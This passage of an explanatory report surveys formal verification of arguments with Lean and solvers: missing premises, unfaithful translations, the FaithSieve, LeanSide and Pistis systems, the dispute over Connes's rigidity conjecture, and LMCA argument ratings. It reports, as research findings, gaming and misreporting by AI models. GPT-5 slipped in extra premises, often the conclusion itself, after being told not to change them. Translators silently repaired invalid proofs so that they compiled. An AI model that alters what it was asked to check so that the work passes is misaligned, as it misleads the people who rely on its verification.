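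Lean needs a proof instead. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. A Lean proof starts with a goal, a conclusion to derive from given premises. Commands called tactics replace the goal with simpler goals until none are left, and a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. A language model can write the tactics because the kernel rejects any invalid proof.

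A careful checker tries to prove both the conclusion and its negation. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which describes a language model that can call a logic solver, distinguishes four possible results. The last column below adds the rating each result suggests.

| Proof of the conclusion | Proof of its negation | Result | Suggested rating for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Not found | Entailed | Valid, given the listed premises |
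| Not found | Found | Contradicted | Broken |
| Not found | Not found | Unknown | None yet |
| Found | Found | Conflicted | None, because the premises contradict one another |

*VeriLogic* (2026) gives an example of a conclusion contradicted by its premises. The premises imply that a man called Elian does not lack refinement. They also state that he either lacks refinement or has good taste, and that he cannot have both good and bad taste. Lean can therefore prove that "Elian has bad taste" is false.

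A conflicted result matters because contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so a proof from them doesn't support any particular one. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found that seven of 203 problems had contradictory premises.

### Harry and *Walden*

Those 203 problems come from *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of reasoning problems in English. In a simplified version of one problem, the premises are that reading a book gives a person knowledge, that gaining knowledge makes a person smarter, and that Harry read *Walden*. The conclusion is that Harry is smarter.

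In first-order logic, ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". If x ranges over people, the argument becomes:

```
1. ∀x ∀y ((Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)) → GainsKnowledge(x))
2. ∀x (GainsKnowledge(x) → Smarter(x))
3. Read(harry, walden)
Conclusion: Smarter(harry)
```

The conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 1 applies only to books, and the premises don't establish that *Walden* is one. A solver can return a counterexample in which nothing is a book, Harry read *Walden*, and he neither gained knowledge nor became smarter. All three premises are true in that situation.

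The counterexample also suggests what is missing. With a fourth premise, Book(walden), premise 1 gives GainsKnowledge(harry) and premise 2 then gives Smarter(harry). In Lean, the repaired argument looks like this:

```
theorem harry_is_smarter
    (Thing : Type) (harry walden : Thing)
    (Book GainsKnowledge Smarter : Thing → Prop)
    (Read : Thing → Thing → Prop)
    (p1 : ∀ x y, Book y ∧ Read x y → GainsKnowledge x)
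    (p2 : ∀ x, GainsKnowledge x → Smarter x)
    (p3 : Read harry walden)
    (p4 : Book walden) :
    Smarter harry :=
  p2 harry (p1 harry walden ⟨p4, p3⟩)
```

The last line is the proof. It uses p4, so anyone who deletes that premise will get an error.

The original argument is gapped, because a reader can easily supply the missing premise. If Harry had read a cereal box instead, the argument would be broken, because the missing premise would be "the cereal box is a book", which is false. The solver would find the same kind of counterexample in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, and someone has to decide whether the missing premise is plausible.

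A translator can hide the gap by adding the premise without recording it. *Safin-1.5* uses the same example and translates "Harry read *Walden*" as Book(walden) ∧ Read(harry, walden). This translation is sensible if the aim is to answer the question correctly, but a rater who uses it will call the argument valid because the solver finds no missing premise.

The system handles another gap in the example more transparently. It phrases the question as whether Harry is "smarter *than before*", which the translation treats as a separate property from "smarter". A language model has to approve an extra premise connecting the two, and the system records it. A rater needs the same record for every premise the translator adds.

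Silent additions are common enough to matter. Kim and colleagues examined 105 cases in which GPT-5 added unstated axioms while trying to prove a conclusion, and 17 of the additions were common-sense knowledge. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a safeguard that accepts a formula only if a formal grammar of English allows it as a reading of the sentence. No ordinary reading of "Harry read *Walden*" includes the claim that *Walden* is a book, so this safeguard should reject a formula that adds it.

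### When the search finds nothing

If a program finds no proof, the step may still be correct. The search may have run out of time, or the proof may need a lemma that nobody has added to the library. Better software can't fully solve this problem, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every argument in first-order logic, whether the conclusion follows.

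Kim and colleagues' results show how much weaker this evidence is than a proof. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate the FOLIO problems into Lean and answer "true" after proving the conclusion, "false" after proving its negation, and "uncertain" otherwise. Both models' "true" and "false" answers were right about 94% of the time, but their overall accuracy of 85% to 87% implies that their "uncertain" answers were right only about three-quarters of the time.

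Some benchmarks count a statement as false if nobody can derive it. This "closed-world" rule makes sense for a train timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) compared Lean's results with the labels in a benchmark that uses this rule. Lean's results matched 99.0% of the "true" labels but only 36.6% of the "false" ones, because a statement counts as false in Lean only if its negation is proved. Most arguments don't list every relevant fact the way a timetable lists every train, so a rater should record a failed proof search as "unknown".

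A counterexample shows that the listed premises don't guarantee the conclusion, so no amount of searching will find a valid proof from them. For example, the step "divisible by 2 and by 6, hence by 12" fails for the number 6, which is divisible by 2 and by 6 but not by 12. The conclusion may still be true in a particular case, such as 24, which is divisible by all three.

That case also shows why the translator has to state the inference in general terms. If the formal claim is "24 is divisible by 12", Lean can prove it by arithmetic without using the bad rule. The claim to check is that *every* number divisible by 2 and by 6 is divisible by 12.

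Powerful software can also hide gaps by filling them in. One of Lean's built-in arithmetic commands automatically proves that a number divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6, so the argument about n³−n would pass even though its author left out the rule about common factors. To detect such gaps, the rater has to limit which steps the software can fill in or record the ones it does.

### Premises from documents and common sense

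*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks reasoning outside mathematics, looking for missing premises and recording where each came from. A language model translates the reasoning one step at a time, and Z3 tests whether each step follows from the earlier statements or contradicts them. If it does neither, the model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. Z3 then tests whether these premises are consistent with the earlier statements and enough to prove the step.

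Their main example is an argument that a boy called Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023:

| Step | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The benefits document |
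| Charlie qualifies | None | |

A reader can use this list to find what to check. For example, a lawyer could check the third premise against the document without rereading the rest of the argument.

VeriCoT sorts failed steps into three types. A "contradiction" conflicts with earlier statements, an "ungrounded" step lacks sufficient premises, and an "untranslatable" step has no adequate formal version. A contradiction suggests the argument is broken. An ungrounded step could be gapped or broken, and an untranslatable one should get no rating.

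Contradictions are easy to confuse with ungrounded steps. Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had been "at most 15", the common-sense premise would contradict it. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and a child of 10 satisfies both limits, so the step would be ungrounded. To find a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

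The researchers tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three datasets. The last column of this table follows from their accuracy figures.

| Dataset | Arguments that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (puzzles with explicit rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
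| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Arguments that passed the check were more likely to have the right answer, especially on ProofWriter. In law and biomedicine, failing the check was little evidence of a wrong answer, because about four-fifths of the arguments that failed still had the right one. These figures measure only whether the answers were right, not whether the steps were.

When the researchers switched off the search for missing premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A checker that never supplies premises would therefore reject almost every argument. But some supplied premises are doubtful, since a model grader accepted only 83.9% of the common-sense premises for the tax arguments in SARA. VeriCoT can prove that a translated argument follows from its premises, but a reader still has to decide whether to accept those premises.

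### Lean results as evidence about single steps

*FaithSieve* uses Lean as one source of evidence for grading proofs. A language model first breaks each step of a proof into smaller transitions and is told not to repair any mistakes. It records the assumptions and the goal before and after each transition.

Formal checking is resource-intensive, so the model selects only the transitions that look most suspicious, about 32% of all transitions on the olympiad problems. It turns each one into an explicit claim. If a proof splits into cases, for example, the claim might be that the cases cover every possibility. A calculator checks plain arithmetic, and Lean checks the other claims. When a claim looks wrong, the system tries to prove its negation or find a counterexample.

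The system marks each claim as passed, refuted or inconclusive. A claim is inconclusive if the search reaches its ten-minute limit or if the system couldn't translate the claim faithfully. The language model then combines these results with its own assessment of the proof and identifies the first faulty step, if there is one.

In one example, a proof reached the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean refuted this step by proving that a is not 4/3. *FaithSieve*'s commentary then gives the right value as 4/5, but adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. This error doesn't affect the Lean result, which only rules out 4/3.

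The researchers compared the full system with GPT-5.4 reading the same proofs once, without formal tools. GPT-4o had written all the proofs, and experts had marked the first error in each incorrect one.

| Measure | Olympiad, GPT-5.4 alone | Olympiad, FaithSieve | University, GPT-5.4 alone | University, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct proofs flagged as wrong | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
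| Incorrect proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

Exact accuracy rose by about nine percentage points on both sets because the system raised fewer false alarms and located the first error more often. It didn't catch more of the incorrect proofs, and on the university problems it missed two more.

Lean accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the formal checks, GPT-5.4 still scored 73.4% on the olympiad problems by reviewing the small transitions in ordinary language. This review raised the exact accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, from 53.7% to 71.1%, and the full system reached 74.0%. The smaller model gained mostly from splitting up the proof, while GPT-5.4 gained mostly from the formal checks.

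Those checks helped only when the system also tested whether each translation matched the original claim. When the researchers loosened this test, GPT-5.4's score fell to 70.9%, below its score alone. Even the normal test accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful translations that experts found in a sample of 135.

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, 137 times as many as a single reading by GPT-5.4. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B on 200 reasoning problems, FaithSieve scored 61.0%, while a vote among 241 readings, which used about as many tokens, scored 51.0%. The better of two more elaborate methods without Lean scored 55.5%.

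### Student proofs in LeanSide

In *LeanSide* (October 2026), Guo, Kothari and colleagues describe a tool that checks proofs that students write in ordinary language. They tried it in a university linear algebra course, so the results concern human proofs, which are often less polished than a model's.

LeanSide divides a proof into its smallest claims and translates each one into a Lean statement. A language model then tries to prove each statement separately. If it proves them all, the system tries to combine them into a proof of the theorem, and marks the original proof as incomplete if that fails.

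LeanSide also keeps the software from filling large gaps unnoticed. The researchers provided a library of ready-made lemmas and labelled the ones that students were expected to prove themselves. LeanSide warns about a large jump if a single step needs more than one labelled lemma, and marks the proof as incomplete if the whole proof needs more than two. The number of lemmas the software supplies is a rough measure of how much the student left out.

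Experts judged 137 proofs from 23 study sessions and found 56 fully correct, 57 erroneous, and 24 incomplete but without errors. LeanSide passed 41 of the 56 correct proofs (73%), wrongly marking 11 as erroneous and 4 as incomplete. It rarely passed a flawed proof. If it rejected nearly all of the other 81 proofs, about one in six of its rejections was wrong. A pass from LeanSide is therefore much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than a rejection is that a proof is flawed.

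The error rate for single steps was lower. Among correct steps that LeanSide had translated faithfully, 40 of 1,020 (about 4%) failed. But the proofs averaged more than eight steps. If each step had an independent 4% chance of failing, about 28% of correct eight-step proofs would contain at least one failure. LeanSide reported errors in only 20% of the correct proofs, perhaps because the failures clustered in a few of them.

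Guo and colleagues found two main reasons why correct steps failed. The lemma library covered the expected solutions, so unusual approaches and true but irrelevant remarks often had no lemma to support them. Students also left out details that a human reader would assume. For example, a student might write P = UΣV without stating the dimensions of the matrices, and LeanSide could then translate the letters as ordinary numbers. The researchers had chosen fast models so that students wouldn't have to wait, and they expect stronger models to reduce these failures.

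Formal checking didn't catch every wrong step either. LeanSide accepted one wrong step because it had classified it as a repetition of a known fact, and it doesn't check repetitions. In 12 other cases, it silently corrected a small mistake during translation, often because the student's version wouldn't compile.

Correct rejections could still be hard to understand. Experts thought that only 61 of 97 error messages about single steps identified the mistake the way a human collaborator would. Lean often reported a low-level detail that it couldn't prove, when the student's mistake was in the idea behind the step. A rater who wants to explain a low score may need to work out the reason separately.

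### Arguments that resist translation

Mathematics is easiest to translate when Lean's library already contains the relevant definitions. FaithSieve gave the exact verdict on all 40 linear algebra proofs in its university set but on only 18 of 30 in convex analysis. In convex optimization it did no better than GPT-5.4 alone. The samples are small, but the results fit the researchers' view that formal checking suits proofs with clear algebraic objects and short derivations.

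Geometry is harder to translate because a diagram can contain premises missing from the text, such as which of three points lies between the other two. In combinatorics, the translator often has to choose a formal model of the objects being counted. If the check then fails, the cause may be that choice rather than an error in the argument.

Another problem is that ordinary words shift in meaning. In the *Walden* argument, "smarter" might mean "better informed" in the premise and "better at reasoning" in the conclusion. Using one symbol for both meanings hides the flaw, while using two makes the argument fail. The translator therefore has to decide what the author meant before running the solver, even though the author may never have decided.

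Many arguments also support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. One example is "Most people who read *Walden* become smarter, and Harry read it, so he probably became smarter." First-order logic has no direct way to express "most" or "probably". If the translator drops both words, the formal argument guarantees a conclusion that the original only called probable. Adding probabilities instead introduces premises that the author never gave.

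Legal rules often have exceptions, which create a similar difficulty. A rule may grant a benefit "unless the applicant has been disqualified". If nobody has suggested that the applicant was disqualified, a court might presume that they were not, but a translator has to add this as a premise before the solver can apply the rule.

Some philosophical arguments are easy to translate. Lean can express the premise "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" directly, so the earlier argument that Bertie ought to marry Madeline would pass as valid, though Lean can't check whether the premise is true.

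## When the checked proof is not the argument that was given

Lean checks a formal proof of a formal statement, while a rater wants to judge a prose argument for a prose claim. The formal statement may mean something different from the prose claim. Even if they match, the formal proof may use different reasoning from the prose argument.

*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates research mathematics into Lean. The paper requires that Lean accept the translation, that the translation contain no placeholders, that its statement mean exactly what the original theorem means, and that its proof follow the original strategy. Lean can certify the first two, barring bugs like the one described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which made Lean 4.33.1 accept a bogus proof. A person or a model has to judge the other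 two.

Suppose the original claim is that 6 divides n³−n for every integer n, and the original proof factors the expression. Each of these translations could pass:

| Formal version | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| The same claim, proved by factoring | The claim is true and the original steps work, apart from any gaps the software filled |
| The same claim, proved by trying all six remainders of n on division by 6 | The claim is true |
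| 6 divides nᵏ−n for every integer n and positive odd k | The claim is true, because it is the case k=3 |
| 6 divides n³−n for every n ≥ 0 | The claim is true when n is not negative |
| The same claim, with "6 divides n³−n" among the premises | Nothing |

Only the first pass is evidence that the original argument is valid.

Mismatched statements are common. Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a benchmark of research-level statements, on which the best agent's translations compiled 61.8% of the time but kept the original meaning only 11.2% of the time. On a different benchmark, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced a translation with the right meaning within four attempts for 79.8% of theorems when it used Jana and colleagues' own system, compared with 41.9% without it.

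In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who read some of the code. One of them, Jack McCarthy, could not find any accurate formalizations in a book where Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. The quoted complaints concern particular books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26.

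### A wrong proof that came back right

Bastounis and colleagues also show what can happen when the statement is right. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and they gave GPT-6 Astra this proof of it:

1. The roots of p are −1, with multiplicity two, and 1, with multiplicity one.
2. Hence p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
3. Both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1, so p(x) is too.

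Step 2 swaps the multiplicities of the two factors. At x = 0, p(x) is 1, but the factorization gives −1. Step 3 is also false, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative on the stated range.

The user asked the chatbot to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The chatbot found the correct multiplicities and returned a correct proof. The theorem is therefore true, but the user's argument is wrong. Swapping the multiplicities repairs it, so a rater might call the error repairable, but no rater should call the argument valid. A translation that kept the original steps would have had to include the claim that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x, which Lean can refute by setting x = 0.

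A chatbot can also turn a correct prose proof into a different proof in Lean. In their second example, the theorem is that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is nonnegative for every real symmetric matrix A. The prose proof changes the basis to make A diagonal, then writes the trace as the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The chatbot's Lean proof skips the change of basis and writes the trace as the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both proofs are correct, but Lean checked only the second.

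Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma bounds the derivatives of one function by those of another, F. The published lemma bounds derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m+4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires derivatives of F up to order m+5.

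The published bound still looks right. Because F has m+4 derivatives, its component at frequency k shrinks like (1+|k|)^−(m+4). Solving the equation loses one power of this decay, and taking m derivatives of the result loses m more, which leaves (1+|k|)^−3. The sum of these terms converges in two dimensions because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4, so it needs one more derivative than necessary.

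A second mismatch is harder to assess. The published paper bounds a pressure term using one quantity, but the Lean bound also depends on another quantity and has a different proof. The published bound can't be derived from the Lean one.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. They argue that the prose proof still needs the same scrutiny as any other. They trace the problem to how models produce these translations. A model revises its code until Lean accepts it, so any valid proof counts as success. If the prose proof contains false steps, Lean will reject any translation that keeps them, so the model can succeed only by departing from the prose proof.

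### Whether faithful translation is possible

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system can always translate faithfully. A textbook might list polynomials with whole-number coefficients, pick one, and define N as the least natural number n for which the polynomial has no natural-number solutions in its other variables. It might then set r = 1/(N+1) and state that (r+1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. No algorithm can decide whether N exists for every polynomial on the list, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

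Lean's conventions can hide this difficulty. The usual command for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The equation x + y − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so N doesn't exist. Lean nevertheless sets N = 0 and r = 1 and accepts the identity.

The impossibility result is correct, but it matters less in practice than it might seem to. It rules out a translator that always decides correctly whether a text makes sense, but a translator could still sometimes answer "unknown", or record "N exists" as an unproved premise, as VeriCoT does with other missing premises. Human readers can't decide every such case either. Church and Turing's theorem puts a similar limit on proof search, yet automated provers are still useful. The wrong proof about p(x) contains no ambiguity of this kind. The chatbot mistranslated it because nobody had required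 the chatbot to keep the proof's steps.

### Separating translation from proof

The same model often writes both the formal statement and its proof, so it can choose a statement it is able to prove. Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this, using the 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from another dataset, Multi-LogiEval. In the single-pass version of the test, the model wrote the premises, conclusion and proof together. In some runs it could choose its answer. In others it had to prove a specified answer or report failure, and some of those prompts included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

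The models mostly reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. A model grader examined 124 wrong answers from the single-pass runs and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. It judged the translation unfaithful in 35% of the wrong answers given after the hint, compared with 16% of the others. These figures cover only wrong answers, but an unfaithful translation can also produce a right one.

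In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the premises and conclusion, and the researchers then told it to prove the conclusion without changing either. GPT-5 nevertheless added premises during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. These runs had usually taken more attempts, which suggests that GPT-5 added premises after failing to find a proof without them. Accuracy on FOLIO also fell, from about 94% of "true" and "false" answers in single-pass runs where the models could choose their answer freely to 71% for GPT-5 and 78% for DeepSeek-R1.

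Separating translation from proof made GPT-5's added premises easy to catch, because a program can compare the premises before and after the proof stage. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises between stages. Its errors were in the original translation, so both stages used the same faulty premises and the comparison did not detect them. In one single-pass run, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model grader missed the change.

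### Following Euclid sentence by sentence

Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so even a faithful statement that nobody tampers with does not ensure that the checked proof follows the original argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts off the excess, and shows that a smaller triangle would then equal a larger one, which is absurd. A shorter Lean proof, which flips the triangle over and lays it on itself, is valid but uses none of Euclid's steps.

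Their system, Pistis, divides a prose proof into segments and requires the formal proof to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments, joined in order, make up the whole prose proof | A script |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes exactly one assertion | Human experts |
| Atomic faithfulness | The formal versions of the assertion and its assumptions keep their meaning | Human experts |
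| Order | The formal assertions appear in the same order as the prose ones | A script |
| Citation | Any proposition that a segment cites appears in the formal proof before that segment's assertion | A script |

Lean separately checks that the proof is sound. The wrong proof about p(x) would fail under these rules, because its false factorization would have to appear as a formal step.

Mao and colleagues applied Pistis to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* and marked 52 gaps. In 33 of these, automated tools could not prove something assumed in a sentence. Two were wrong citations, and the other 17 were of various kinds. One wrong citation comes from the modern edition rather than from Euclid. Where the proof halves a line, the edition cites the proposition about halving an angle instead of the next one, about halving a line. A proof search that only had to reach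 the conclusion could have succeeded without revealing this error.

Pistis can also refute a proof by proving a step false or by finding a figure that satisfies the premises but not the step. One step in an AI-written proof about isosceles triangles was that an angle below the base is a right angle. The base angles are always acute, so the angle below is always obtuse, and Lean proved the negation of the step.

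Fourteen reviewers who knew Lean and geometry compared a sample of these proofs with an earlier formalization of Book I, without knowing which was which. On average, they rated the new proofs 4.52 for how closely they followed Euclid's steps, and the earlier ones 3.68. This is good evidence that the method improves faithfulness in geometry, but an expert still has to approve each segment. Mao and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A formal proof has to fill the gaps in the original, so it can't match the original exactly.

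### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, including a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. Every discrete group has an associated algebra, called its group von Neumann algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that for infinite groups that are ICC and have property (T), the algebra determines the group. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many different groups of this kind that all have the same algebra, and formalized the result in Lean.

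In September J. L. Nielsen argued that the disproof was invalid and that the conjecture remained open. According to the paper's abstract, quoted on the social network Mathstodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, found two independent failures, and formalized both in Lean without errors or a "sorry".

Both sides therefore had Lean code that compiled. If Lean is consistent and neither side's code exploits a bug, they cannot have proved a statement and its negation, so at least one of the formal results must mean something different from what its author says. Someone has to check whether Nielsen's obstructions apply to the groups that OpenAI defined, and whether OpenAI's definitions match the standard ones, because compiling more code won't settle either question.

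*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a separate counterexample to the conjecture, developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and drafted before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou also explains how the two constructions are related. Each combines a commutative group D with a group H that acts on it. The resulting algebra depends on how H acts on a probability space built from D, and different groups can give equivalent actions.

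OpenAI keeps H fixed and changes D. In the basic pair, only one version of D has elements of order four. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so any element of order four in the combined group must come from D. Only one of the two combined groups therefore has such elements, so they are not isomorphic. Zhou instead keeps both D and H and changes the action. A third counterexample, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, uses other groups.

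The conjecture is therefore false even if OpenAI's construction fails, and Nielsen's last sentence is wrong unless the other counterexamples fail too. Lean only partly supports Zhou's result, though. Zhou used Lean to check selected parts of the argument, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a "conditional" formalization of it.

OpenAI's stronger claim, that there are infinitely many such groups with the same algebra, has less independent support. Zhou describes the infinite family without objection, but didn't set out to check it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, found one review of this result, which judged the main construction sound. They also note that Zhou's pair of groups doesn't reproduce the infinite family. MathWorld, an online reference work, accepts the family and uses it to answer a further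 question, but its entry is weak evidence that anyone checked the proof. On balance this evidence favours OpenAI, although none of it answers Nielsen's two objections.

Critics can mistranslate a proof too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an objection to another of the ten results, which is about quantum games. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the reviewers withdrew the objection because that formula wasn't in the paper.

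### Checking a translation

The most direct check is to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This can be much quicker than reading the proof. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can let Lean check most of them. The reader must know Lean's conventions, though. For example, "the least n such that…" returns 0 in Lean when there is no such n, so code that uses it can look harmless to a reader who doesn't know this.

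Another check is to have two people or models translate the statement independently, then prove in Lean that each version implies the other. If the proof fails, the difference between the versions often shows where the prose was ambiguous. The proof has to be limited to simple steps, because any two true statements logically imply each other. Without that limit, "6 divides n³−n for every integer n" would count as equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes". This check misses errors that both translators make.

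A model can also translate the Lean code back into prose, preferably without seeing the original, so that someone who doesn't know Lean can compare the two texts. Bastounis and colleagues object that this second translation may also be unfaithful. For example, the model might translate Lean's command back into "the least n", which would hide the problem again. A match is therefore weak evidence that the Lean code is faithful to the original, but a mismatch is still worth investigating because it can reveal a dropped condition or a changed quantifier.

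These checks mostly concern statements. Jana and colleagues say no reliable automatic check exists for proofs, because the current ones depend on model graders. One of them, FaithformBench, tests whether a translator silently repairs invalid steps, as the chatbot did with p(x), and found that such repairs are pervasive. Anyone who plans to use a translator for grading can run the same test by planting errors in a few proofs and counting how many the translator turns into code that passes.

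The most informative check compares the prose proof and the Lean proof lemma by lemma. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that pairs its statements with the Lean declarations that prove them and notes where the two differ. For example, one formal definition requires every point in a graph to have at least seven connections, while the prose requires only five. The difference is harmless because every random graph in the paper has more than seven. The Lean proof also skips one part of a lemma and derives a later result directly, so Lean has not checked that part. A rater judging the prose proof has to check it by hand.

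## Rating arguments that cannot be proved or refuted

Lean can check whether a conclusion about utilitarianism follows from given premises, but people who disagree about utilitarianism mostly disagree about the premises. Arguments about free will, voting systems and the risks of advanced AI have the same difficulty. There is no agreed method for settling such questions, so a rater has to judge how strongly each argument supports its conclusion.

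The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset tests whether models can make such judgments. Each item pairs a *position*, which may be a short claim or a whole blog post, with a *critique* meant to refute it. Experts rate the critique, and a model does well if its ratings are close to theirs.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate how people can agree about an objection while disagreeing about the conclusion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob replies that it struggles with infinite amounts of happiness. If Alice didn't address such cases, even a committed utilitarian can admit that Bob has found a problem. But his reply is nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases, and an opponent of utilitarianism can see that too. Both judgments depend on what Alice wrote, so raters always see the position along with the critique.

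Earlier datasets mostly set simpler tasks than LMCA. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turned 33 of them into 46 tasks, such as labelling an argument's quality as low, medium or high. LMCA's raters typically spent 5 to 15 minutes on even a short item and gave it seven ratings.

### The seven ratings

Each rating runs from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
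| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true, giving more weight to the statements that matter most to it? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | What share of the text contributes nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one problem? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

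Strength times centrality measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. In an example from the rubric, X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would establish Z. Z therefore has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X completely would lower that to 50%, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3.

If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 1/2. X falls to 25%, and Z falls to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. This is a relative drop of one sixth from 75%, which equals 1/3 × 1/2. The product is exact here because the drop in Z's probability is proportional to the drop in X's.

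Multiplying centrality by strength also removes an ambiguity. Suppose a critique proves that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, fails some criterion, and the critic wrongly insists that the criterion is important. One rater may consider this a central attack that fails, because the critic hasn't shown that approval voting lacks anything important. Another may consider it a successful attack on an unimportant point. Their centrality and strength ratings will be far apart, but the products will be similar because the raters agree about how much damage the critique does.

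Two raters also disagreed about the centrality and strength of a real critique of approval voting but gave it the same overall score. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the dataset, gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying the two ratings gives 0.34 for Cooper and 0.32 for Finnveden, and both chose 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to settle disagreements about centrality or strength alone.

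Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers a critique's correctness but not its strength. Rating strength this way resembles scoring a proof only by the steps that its conclusion needs. A critique that only says the position "does not justify its claims" should generally get a strength of 0, because it doesn't identify a flaw.

Strength also doesn't depend on how confidently the critic writes. "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" get the same strength rating if the same reasons follow. An overstated conclusion can lower the correctness rating, and perhaps the overall one, but LMCA has no separate rating for overstatement. LMCA mostly tests whether a model can judge how much support an argument gives.

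### Aunt Dahlia and the word "ought"

A more ambitious position in LMCA uses the valid but almost certainly unsound argument about Aunt Dahlia to claim that a conclusion about what someone ought to do can follow from purely factual premises. Philosophers have long debated whether this is possible. The argument's premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and the position treats both as factual.

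The first premise describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. One critique includes the objection that this premise already contains an "ought", but the word appears only as part of her belief.

A better critique is that the second premise contains a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it.

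Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought". The three experts gave the better critique at least 0.95 overall and the other at most 0.05. They rejected the weaker critique for its reasoning, much as a proof grader would reject a solution that has the right answer but contains a false step.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the weaker critique very differently:

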